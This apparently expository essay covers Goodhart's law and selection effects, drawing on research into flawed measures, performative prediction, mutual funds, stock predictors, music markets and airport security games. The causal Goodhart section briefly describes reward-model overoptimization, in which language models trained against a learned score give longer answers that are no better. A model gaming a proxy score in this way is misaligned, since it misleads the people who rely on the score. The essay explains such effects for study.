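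Some of the shortfall came from doubts about what the other player would do. When Ali and colleagues replaced the informed player with a computer whose rule the subjects knew, the share who made every predicted choice rose to 40%. These subjects then answered questions about what they could infer from the computer's vote, and almost 90% got every answer right. Many still voted against the prediction when they played again. Over three quarters of those who did had answered every question correctly, so most of them evidently understood the inference but failed to use it.

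Ali and colleagues suspected that people learn bad news from experience more readily than good news, because someone who wrongly trusts an opponent loses money and notices, while someone who wrongly plays safe never finds out what they missed. To test this, they showed some subjects only their own payoffs after each round, and also showed others what the risky option would have paid. With the extra information, the share choosing the risky option in aligned rounds rose from 63% to 76%, while the share playing safe in opposed rounds rose only from 78% to 82%.

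### When selecting on a flawed measure does harm

A chooser can be disappointed and still do better than by picking at random. If the error in the measure is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score is never worse on average than selecting at random, because a better option needs less upward error to reach any given score and so is at least as likely to reach it as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves this result as an exercise.

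How much selection helps depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error, and ask what happens as the chooser keeps only the options with the very highest measures. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if selecting harder stops helping and "strong" if it does harm.

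If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, the expected value of the goal rises for a while and then levels off.

Power-law errors are worse because extreme errors are much more common, and an error known to exceed some amount exceeds it by an average margin proportional to that amount. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1, a candidate needs a measure of at least 10 to pass, and the average margin is 40%. A candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average error of 14, for a measure of 14. A candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass have an average error of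 12.6, for a measure of 13.6. The worst candidates that pass therefore have the highest measures on average. As the bar rises, the expected goal first increases, then falls back to what it would be with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, they advise against keeping much less than the top half. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If errors are normal and the correlation is 0.99, their formula implies that the measure remains useful until the chooser is keeping about one option in 50 billion, so the correlation alone is a very poor guide to how selective one can safely be.

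Choosing the option with the highest estimate can do worse than choosing at random when the error depends on the true value. Suppose 90 options out of 100 are worth 50, and their estimates are exact. The other ten are worth 0, and each has a 10% chance of being estimated at 90 and is otherwise estimated at −10, so their errors also average zero. The chance that at least one of these ten is estimated at 90, and so a worthless option is chosen, is 65%. The chosen option is therefore worth about 17 on average, compared with 45 for a random choice.

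Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In their normal case, let the goal have variance *a*, the error variance *b*, and the two a covariance of *c*. Under hard selection, each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

When *c* is zero, this is the shrinkage factor *k*. They call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure disappears. But this conclusion depends on their assumption that the goal varies more than the error. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point on the measure.

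The paper also covers a case with thick-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Hard selection then drives the goal down to its minimum, which is the paper's definition of "strong". Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail is somewhat thinner. Doubling the bar divides the expected goal by 4 when the error's density falls with the third power of its size, and by 16 when it falls with the fifth.

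El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them, and a measure of user satisfaction that underestimates how fast this happens. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction, but the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. Another setting had a true score of 56,539.

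The chosen option can disappoint even when the measurement has no noise. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the measure of happiness was exact and the harm came from leaving beauty out. Neth builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that, if resources are limited and increasing any valuable feature uses some of them, maximising the measured features drives every unmeasured one to its minimum. If an unmeasured feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured one.

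Whether that is harmful depends on how much the unmeasured features matter, and Neth proposes two conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state keeps some unmeasured feature above its minimum, so maximising the measure misses the best outcome. Under the stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the measure then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

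Someone who starts with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty meets both conditions, because every state without beauty is worse than that start. Someone who starts with 2 of each meets only the first. In either case, maximising happiness alone ends about 2.4 points below the best state, so a way to measure and maximise the true value instead would be worth up to that much.

These results concern the long run and don't show when the harm begins. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising once things start to get worse. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, which may be hard to tell if the effects are slow to appear.

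### The lottery test

Choosing an option did not change its value if the option would have delivered the same value had a sealed lottery assigned it to the chooser, so that nobody could forecast the result or react to it.

Suppose a company tests ten algorithms on the same few hundred questions and adopts the one with the highest score. In use, it does worse than its score suggested. If the company had picked the same algorithm by lottery, it would have made the same mistakes, but the company would have expected less of it without the high score.

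The lottery must assign the same option, not just one of the same kind. Someone given a car drawn at random from every car in town would, on average, get a better one than someone who answered an advertisement, but this compares different cars. If a particular car has a worn gearbox, the gearbox is equally worn whether the new owner got the car by lottery or through the advertisement.

The restaurant that the diner recommended fails the test, because a guest sent there by a sealed lottery would have found it quiet. The answer is harder to guess for a share-picking rule that did well until someone published it. The rule may only have been lucky in the old data, or investors may have read about it and traded the profit away.

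## When being chosen acts on the option

An option can get worse because people choose it, even if none of them means harm. When many drivers take a shortcut to save time, or many savers join a fund to share its profits, they use up the advantage that attracted them. Other options get better as more people choose them.

### Causal Goodhart effects

In a causal Goodhart failure, someone changes a proxy for a goal, but the change does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models too hard for a learned score, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A scoring model that learns this pattern will give longer answers higher scores, and optimising for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

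Suppose a writer who knows one useful fact writes 100 words, and a writer who knows three writes 300. A reader who picks the longest of several existing answers gets three facts. But if the reader demands 300 words, everyone will write 300, and the writer who knows one fact will still supply only one. The reader then has to get through 300 words instead of 100 to find it.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide causal failure by how the proxy and the goal are related. The goal may cause the proxy, as when a fever raises the reading on a thermometer. Cooling the thermometer then does nothing for the patient. Or something else may cause both, as when a writer's knowledge makes their work both longer and better. Acting on the proxy helps only if the proxy influences the goal, and it can also do harm through side effects.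 For example, putting basketball players in high heels would make them taller but hardly able to run.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models describe how people behaved in the past. But people decide how much to save, hire or charge partly based on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the models describe.

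Lucas argued that a model could describe the old behaviour perfectly, and forecast well while the policy stayed the same, yet be useless to a government considering a different policy. In the identity, his critique concerns the loss caused by the choice, *v*₀ − *v*₁, and would apply even if the selection error, *u* − *v*₀, were zero.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when prices rise as fast as people expect, and falls by half a point for each point that inflation exceeds expectations. For years inflation has fluctuated around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist studying the records will correctly find that each extra point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore aims for 6% inflation, hoping to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works while people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment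 returns to 5% and inflation is still 6%.

Surprising people once would have worked, but doing it as a rule does not, just as defying the scout's report works only until the turret crew adapts.

Keynesian economists questioned how much of the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s the critique could explain. They tried to test whether policy changes had shifted people's behaviour, and mostly looked for other causes. The critique gives a reason to expect behaviour to change with policy, but economists need data to find out how much it changes.

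### Crowding

Suppose a share *x* of people choose an option, and its advantage over the alternative is

$$a - bx$$

Here *a* is the option's advantage when nobody else takes it, and *b* is how quickly that advantage shrinks as more people take the option. The advantage disappears when *x* reaches *a*/*b*. If *a* is larger than *b*, some advantage remains even when everyone takes the option.

Say a shortcut saves 20 minutes when it is empty, and half a minute less for every 1% of the town's drivers who use it. Then *a* is 20 and *b* is 50, and the saving disappears once 40% of drivers take the shortcut. Drivers who can see how long each route takes will tend to settle at this share, because below 40% more of them gain by switching to the shortcut, and above 40% some gain by leaving it. The town then gains nothing from the shortcut. If only 20% of drivers used it, each of them would save 10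 minutes and nobody else would be worse off. But more drivers would join, because each considers only their own saving and not the delay they cause to others.

If an app measures the saving while 10% of drivers use the shortcut, it will correctly find that the shortcut saves 15 minutes. If the app then recommends the shortcut and 60% of drivers take it, they each lose 10 minutes. The recommendation lowered the shortcut's value by 25 minutes, although no single driver noticeably slowed it down. Whether choosing an option changes its value can therefore depend on who counts as the chooser. *v*₀ and *v*₁ are almost the same for one driver, but they differ by 25 minutes for the app.

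### Why good funds stop beating the market

Investors put money into mutual funds that have done well, even though past performance is a poor guide to how a fund will do next. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that this pattern could arise if managers differ in skill and investors respond sensibly to their records. Many economists had taken the pattern to mean that good performance is luck and that the investors are irrational.

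In their model a manager can beat the market by some amount before costs, which investors estimate at φ. Running a larger fund is more expensive per dollar, because big trades move prices against the fund and good ideas run out. If this cost rises in proportion to the fund's size *q*, and the manager charges a fee *f*, investors can expect to beat the market by

$$\varphi - f - bq$$

This is the crowding model with φ − *f* in place of *a*. Investors add money while the expression is positive and withdraw it when it is negative, so the fund's size settles at (φ − *f*)/*b*.

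Berk and Green estimate that new managers' skill averages 6.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 6%, and that the fee is 1.5%. If each extra $100 million lowers a fund's return by one percentage point, an average new manager's fund grows to $500 million, where its investors can expect to do no better than the market.

Suppose the fund beats the market by 12 points in its first year. Yearly returns are noisy, with a standard deviation of 20%, so the shrinkage factor *k* is 36/(36 + 400), or about a twelfth. Investors should raise their estimate of the manager's skill by only 1 point, to 7.5%. If the fund stayed at $500 million, they could expect it to beat the market by 1 point the next year. But investors add money until the fund reaches $600 million, where its expected advantage is zero again. An investor who had hoped for another 12 points would, on average, fall short by all 12, with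 11 due to selection error and 1 due to the fund being chosen.

So the loss from being chosen can wipe out an option's whole remaining advantage and still be a small part of the disappointment. Funds whose performance doesn't last may therefore still have skilled managers, who collect the profits from their skill as fees on a larger fund.

Managers can do better still by investing only part of the money actively. With the numbers above, a manager with a skill of 6.5% makes the most profit by actively investing $325 million. In the fuller version of the model, this manager accepts about $704 million, puts the other $379 million into an index fund that tracks the market, and charges the 1.5% fee on all of it. The fee brings in $10.6 million a year rather than $7.5 million, and investors still expect to match the market.

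Berk and Green fitted their model to how often funds close and how strongly money follows performance, and estimated that about 80% of managers have enough skill to cover their fees on the first dollar they manage. That is a high figure for an industry that doesn't beat the market on average, and it depends heavily on the model being right. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles cases where investment returns themselves move a fund away from its best size. Data from 32 countries also fit the model poorly. In most of them larger funds don't earn lower returns, and inflows do little to end a run of good performance, even in the United States.

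### Stock predictors before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated luck from the effect of investors following published share-picking rules. They used the period between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, when the researchers had already picked the rule but most investors had not yet read about it.

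McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors of share returns, such as a company's size, debt or recent share price, from 80 studies in peer-reviewed journals. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month over the periods that the original studies covered. Compared with each predictor's own returns in those periods, they found that monthly returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

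In the identity, *u* is 0.582, *v*₀ is about 0.432 and *v*₁ is about 0.245. The 26% fall estimates the selection error, which arises because researchers try many predictors and journals prefer the ones that worked. The further fall of 32% of the original return estimates the effect of investors choosing the predictor after reading about it.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on the selection error and the 32% as a lower bound on the effect of publication, because some traders probably heard about the research before publication. The timing of the decline gives this some support. Returns that were due to luck should fall as soon as the sample ends, but these held up for the first 12 months afterward and only then dropped by more than 0.2 points. McLean and Pontiff advise caution with such fine divisions of the data.

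The second fall could also have come from market changes unrelated to publication. Trading became cheaper and hedge funds multiplied, so profits from mispriced shares might have shrunk anyway. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with one another in the same month. The two falls became 0.179 and 0.310 points, which leaves 0.131 points for publication, about 30% less than the earlier 0.187.

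Other findings fit the idea that readers' trading reduced the profits. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against those with low predicted returns. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which are harder for readers to exploit. If the original returns had been a fair reward for risk, publication should have made no difference, because investors would have had no reason to change what they held.

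Other evidence suggests that selection error matters more than these figures imply. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks at which published strategies lose most of their return per unit of risk. The year of publication explains 30% of the variation, with newer strategies losing more, which could reflect either faster followers or more searching through the same data. The other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, point to searching. Strategies that researchers found simply by searching through data kept about 51% of their original returns after the samples ended, compared with 53% for published ones. This similarity suggests that publication may not be what causes the decay, although traders can search through data too and may also have crowded into the unpublished strategies.

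Being chosen can also raise returns for a while. Investors who act on a newly published predictor push up the prices of shares with high predicted returns, so people who already hold those shares gain. McLean and Pontiff looked for this effect in portfolios that change slowly, where it should be easiest to see, and found only weak evidence of it.

### Options that improve when people choose them

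A messaging app is worth more to you when more of your friends use it. Suppose everyone in a town must pick one of two apps that can't exchange messages. If a share *x* of people use app A, then A is worth 10 + 40*x* to each of its users, and app B is worth 20 + 40(1 − *x*) to each of its users. B is the better product, and if everyone used it, each person would get 60. But if everyone uses A, each person gets 50, and someone who switches to B alone gets only 20.

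The two apps are equally attractive when 62.5% of people use A. This is a tipping point, unlike the 40% at which the shortcut settles. If slightly more people use A, it becomes the better choice and attracts everyone else, and if slightly fewer do, everyone ends up on B. A confident forecast that A will win can therefore cause A to win. The forecaster's estimate of A may have been too high when the app was empty but correct once people had joined.

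This is easy to confuse with success that feeds on itself while the product stays the same. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied that kind of success on a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. There were eight worlds, each with about 700 people, and all began with zero downloads, so in effect the same market ran eight times.

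Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts saw the songs in a list with the most popular at the top. The table uses figures for the original data from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds or, for visitors who saw no counts, between two random halves of that group.

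| | Inequality | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, counts hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid, counts visible | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Lists, counts hidden | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| List sorted by downloads, counts visible | 0.51 | 1.27 |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.27 percentage points is large. Songs that did best without visible counts seldom did badly in the other worlds, and the least popular seldom did well, but the rest could do either.

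Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who couldn't see download counts. By that definition popularity could not have changed quality, so the experiment's main results concern only success. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that knowing a song was popular did not make visitors enjoy it more. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but hardly affected whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

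Their evidence for this is partly indirect. They simulated visitors who were more likely to try popular songs, but who were no more likely to download a song after trying it than people who saw no counts. The simulation reproduced the inequality and unpredictability fairly well. In the original data, the share of listens that led to a download was also similar with and without visible counts, at 30% and 29% in the first experiment and 40% and 39% in the second. These are averages over all songs, so they don't rule out a small boost for the hits.

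In the second experiment, popular songs were also at the top of the list, so their position as well as their counts drew people to them. Some later experiments tried to separate the two. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), one of these found that rank did more than social influence to make success unpredictable. Another music-market experiment, run in a supervised computer lab rather than on the web, found no evidence that social influence had an effect.

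Visible popularity can still help listeners find songs they will like. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the sorted list from about 2,500 listens to 100,000, downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, because the simulated listeners were trying better songs. False popularity has the opposite effect, as Salganik and Watts (2008) found in *Leading the Herd Astray*. Downloads fell when they displayed the reverse of the songs' true popularity in a market with 12,207 participants.

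Such mistakes usually correct themselves, according to van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Suppose only 15% of people would prefer song A to song B if left alone, but 95% of the early listeners happen to choose A. If later listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to the earlier choices, 55% of them will choose A. Once there are as many later listeners as early ones, A's overall share will have fallen to 75%, and 45% of the next listeners will choose it. A keeps its lead only if each new group is at least as likely to choose it as the previous ones were. In six earlier experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed, the better options were gaining ground, and in a longer experiment that van de Rijt ran, they won every time.

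That argument holds only if an option's popularity doesn't affect its value. If 95% of people use messaging app A, then A is worth 48 and B is worth 22, so even newcomers who judge accurately for themselves will choose A.

### Performative prediction

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict.

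Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a predictive model. Once someone deploys the model, the world produces data with a distribution *D*(θ), which depends on θ. In the "do" notation, it is the distribution given do(θ). A loss function ℓ measures how bad each prediction is, and the model's expected loss on the data it brings about is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

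A model is *performatively optimal* if it makes this as small as possible. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Retraining a stable model on the data collected after its deployment gives the same model back. A stable model performs better on that data than any other model would, whereas an optimal model performs best when each model is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

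Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can also stand for borrowers. Say half the borrowers are risky and half are safe. The model predicts that risky borrowers will default with probability 0.5 + θ, and they in fact default with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ. For safe borrowers both plus signs after 0.5 become minus signs. The number μ is the real difference between the groups, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. If the loss is the squared error, then

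$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is 0.333. The table compares these values with setting θ equal to μ, which does not account for the model's own influence.

| Model | Predicted default rate, risky borrowers | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
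| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are correct. The optimal model exaggerates, which makes risky borrowers default more and safe ones less. Both groups become easier to predict, so the model's average error is smaller. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. Risky borrowers would be better off with the model that underestimated their defaults.

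A bank that started with the 70% prediction and kept retraining would move to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon reach 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In the general theorem, ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function must curve upwards at least as sharply as γ, and its slope must change no faster than β as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If any of these conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

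For a forecast of a single number with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the data move less than the forecast does. Suppose the traffic app forecasts how many minutes the shortcut will save, and each forecast minute attracts 1% of drivers. Each 1% of drivers reduces the saving by half a minute, so ε is 0.5. If the app first forecasts 20 minutes and then always forecasts the latest result, its forecasts go to 10, 15, 12.5 and so on, settling at about 13.3. If each forecast minute attracts 3% of drivers, ε is 1.5. A forecast of 20 minutes then sends 60% of drivers to the shortcut and they lose 10 minutes, so the next day the app sends nobody and the shortcut again saves 20. The app repeats this cycle and never reaches 8 minutes, the forecast that would be exactly right.

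Smaller updates can solve this. If the app moves its forecast only halfway towards each new result, the forecast goes from 20 to 5, then 8.75, then 7.8, and settles at 8. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that similarly slow retraining to prevent large jumps. It also warns that seeking stability may favour models that make the data less varied, and so increase bias.

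When retraining converges, the result is often nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. But an optimal model may be hard to find by minimizing *PR*(θ) directly, because *PR*(θ) can be non-convex even when the loss is convex.

Some problems have no stable model. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learning algorithm with "sublinear regret" converges to stability. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The alternating forecasts don't meet this condition,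 because they are always off by 1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have been off by only 0.5. In such a problem, an algorithm can be stable only as a mixture of models. If it forecasts 0.5 half the time and slightly less the other half, the outcomes average 0.5, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on them.

Similar questions arise when developers train a language model on text that earlier models wrote. Doing this repeatedly can make the output lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. According to the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining generative models converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the stability results to language models retrained on their own output.

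The original theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption can fail because people often take time to react. Returns on the published stock predictors were still falling in the third and fourth years after publication, so a model retrained after one year would not have accounted for much of the decline.

### Surrogate metrics as feedback

A talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, treats optimising a surrogate metric as a feedback loop, like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights rise and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they fall and open it. The supply of steam follows the demand for it. Similarly, someone who optimises a surrogate metric hopes that each improvement in the metric will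 come with an improvement in the real target. The talk argues that optimisation stops being useful when the two no longer improve together, whatever the correlation between them.

Suppose a company makes ten updates to a product, and each raises the metric by one point. The first eight also raise customer satisfaction by one point, but the last two lower it by one. Across all eleven versions, including the original, the correlation between the metric and satisfaction is still 0.93. A manager who relied on that correlation would approve the next update, although the last two had made the product worse.

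## When an opponent responds to the choice

Drivers who crowd a shortcut spoil it for one another unintentionally. An opponent can do more harm by studying how a person chooses and arranging the situation to serve the opponent's own aims. Once people know that a bank, a hospital or a police force relies on some measure, they have a reason to influence that measure to get what they want.

### How people turn a measure to their own ends

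In the simplest adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, someone with their own goal learns which measure the chooser will use and sorts the options beforehand, without anyone offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant link this to Campbell's law, the observation that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt that number.

Suppose an employer hires whoever interviews best, and a recruitment agency draws up the shortlist. The agency knows four candidates and earns a higher fee on two of them.

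| Candidate | Agency's fee | True skill | Interview score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 4 | 6 |
| B | High | 4 | 2 |
| C | Low | 5 | 7 |
| D | Low | 5 | 3 |

An employer who met all four candidates would hire C. If the agency sends only A and D, the employer hires A, who is less skilled than C but earns the agency more. The agency hasn't lied, and the shortlist looks fair because it includes one candidate with a high fee and one with a low fee.

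Manheim and Garrabrant's model works the same way. The chooser's measure is their goal plus an error, and the other party selects options by multiplying that error by its own goal. This keeps options that are overrated and good for the other party, and options that are underrated and bad for it. The chooser then rejects the underrated ones. If the errors average zero, the other party's selection rule is uncorrelated with its goal until the chooser's selection creates a correlation.

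The employer cannot detect this from their disappointment with A, because A and C both have a skill level 2 points below their interview scores. The agency harmed the employer by removing C from the list.

The other adversarial failures begin when the chooser offers a reward for a high score. In a "normal cobra effect", people who want the reward raise the measure through a cause that the chooser had ignored, as the breeders did when the British paid for dead cobras. In a "non-causal cobra effect", they select cases that score well without changing anything. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival may turn away the sickest. The survival rate rises, although the surgeon operates no better than before. To detect this, a hospital would have to look at the patients who never had an operation, because the death certificates could all be accurate.

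### Applicants who fake and applicants who improve

Moritz Hardt and co-authors studied a formal version of this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and applicants then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes, but their true merit stays the same. The decision-maker should therefore pick the rule that sorts applicants best after they have reacted to it. This is a special case of performative prediction, because the published rule changes the data.

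Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those whose honest score is at least 60 will repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and faking costs $100 a point. If the bank accepts everyone who scores 60, applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 will fake the missing points, get loans and default. If it raises the bar to 70, only people with an honest score of at least 60 can afford to reach it, so the bank lends only to those who will repay. But reliable borrowers between 60 and 70 must now fake points too, which costs them $500 on average if their scores are evenly spread.

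Now suppose the same money buys a real improvement, such as paying off old debts, and anyone who reaches 60 this way will repay. A bar of 60 then turns applicants between 50 and 60 into reliable borrowers. Raising it to 70 would exclude them and make others pay for an improvement that the bank doesn't need.

In the identity, faking raises an applicant's estimate *u* and leaves their value unchanged, while improvement raises the delivered value *v*₁. In either case, the bank would at first see a cluster of applicants just above the bar. It could distinguish faking from improvement by whether those applicants repay. Many features allow some of both. For example, a student who takes a course to prepare for an exam may learn the subject and also how to guess well.

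### Two targets and one guard

Applicants who fake information want a loan, and the bank's loss is a side effect. In other conflicts, one side gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose a company keeps $3 million of goods in a depot and $1 million in a shop, and has one guard. Each night a thief tries to rob one of them. The thief gets everything there if the guard is at the other place, and nothing otherwise. Neither the company nor the thief knows the other's choice in advance.

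Let *p* be the probability that the company puts the guard at the depot. In millions of dollars, the thief can expect 3(1 − *p*) from attacking the depot and *p* from attacking the shop. A thief who knows *p* will choose the larger of the two, so the company should make the larger one as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, so the best *p* is where they are equal:

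$$3(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The thief can then expect $750,000 from either target.

The thief's odds follow the same way. If the thief attacks the depot with probability *a*, the company's expected loss is 1 − *a* with the guard at the depot and 3*a* with the guard at the shop. The two losses are equal when *a* is one quarter. If the thief attacked the depot more often than that, the company could do better by guarding the depot every night.

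So the thief attacks the shop on three nights out of four, even though the depot holds three times as much. Attacks succeed 25% of the time at the depot and 75% at the shop. The guard has made the average take from each target equal, so a target's value no longer predicts how much an attack on it will bring in.

Guarding the shop more would increase the company's losses. A manager could easily misread the records and want to do it anyway, because nine out of ten successful thefts happen there. But if the guard spent half the nights at the shop, the thief would switch to the depot and take an average of $1.5 million, twice as much as before.

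### When randomising works

The company's method is called minimax because it minimises the most that the opponent can gain. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in games like this one, where two players have opposed interests and a finite number of options, the lowest average gain that one player can hold the other to equals the highest average gain that the other can guarantee. Here, the company can hold the thief to an average of $750,000, and the thief can be sure of getting that much. The two strategies also form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

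Minimax is a cautious rule. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the usual argument for it assumes the players can replicate each other's reasoning. Against a thief who can't, the company may do better with a different strategy. The table gives the company's average nightly loss, in millions of dollars.

| Where the guard goes | Thief always attacks the depot | Thief knows the odds | Thief sees the guard |
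|---|---|---|---|
| Depot every night | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Depot on 75% of nights, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Depot or shop by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

As with the turret, randomising protects the company against a thief who has only studied its habits, but not against one who looks through the window first. The thief who looks gets an average of $1.5 million if the guard's position is random, but only $1 million if the guard never leaves the depot.

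### Announcing the odds

The company would lose nothing by publishing its 75%, since the thief can do no better after reading it. If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, publishing the odds can even help the company.

Suppose the thief's van holds only $1 million of goods, so both targets are equally attractive to the thief. A break-in at the depot still costs the company $3 million, because it ruins the rest of the stock. If both sides choose in secret, then in equilibrium the guard is at each place half the time, the thief goes to the depot a quarter of the time, and the company loses an average of $750,000. If the company instead announces that it will guard the depot 51% of the time, the thief will pick the shop, where the chance of success is slightly higher, and the company's average loss falls to $510,000.

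This only works if the company keeps its word. Once the thief is heading for the shop, the company would like to send the guard there, and a thief who expected that would go to the depot instead.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds. It suits security work because attackers can often watch a place for weeks before they act. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that police at Los Angeles International Airport have used since August 2007 to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. The program covers valuable targets more often and allows for several types of attacker. Previously the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so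 a patient observer could have worked out where the next one would be.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collects the evidence that ARMOR works. Milind Tambe, a co-author, helped build the system. In the paper's model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that patrolled all the terminals equally often at random. ARMOR was bound to do better with equal numbers of teams, because it computes the best schedule for that same model, but the size of its advantage is informative.

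The model relies on experts' guesses about what an attack would cost. When Taylor and colleagues multiplied those costs by four, the best schedules for one and three checkpoints did not change, and the best schedule for two checkpoints changed slightly. The model also assumes that an attacker who finds two targets equally attractive will choose the one that the police would prefer. Taylor and colleagues got similar results when they assumed the opposite.

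They also cite laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played attackers choosing where to steal gold from pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition, whether the volunteers knew the defenders' odds exactly or not at all. Real attackers may behave differently.

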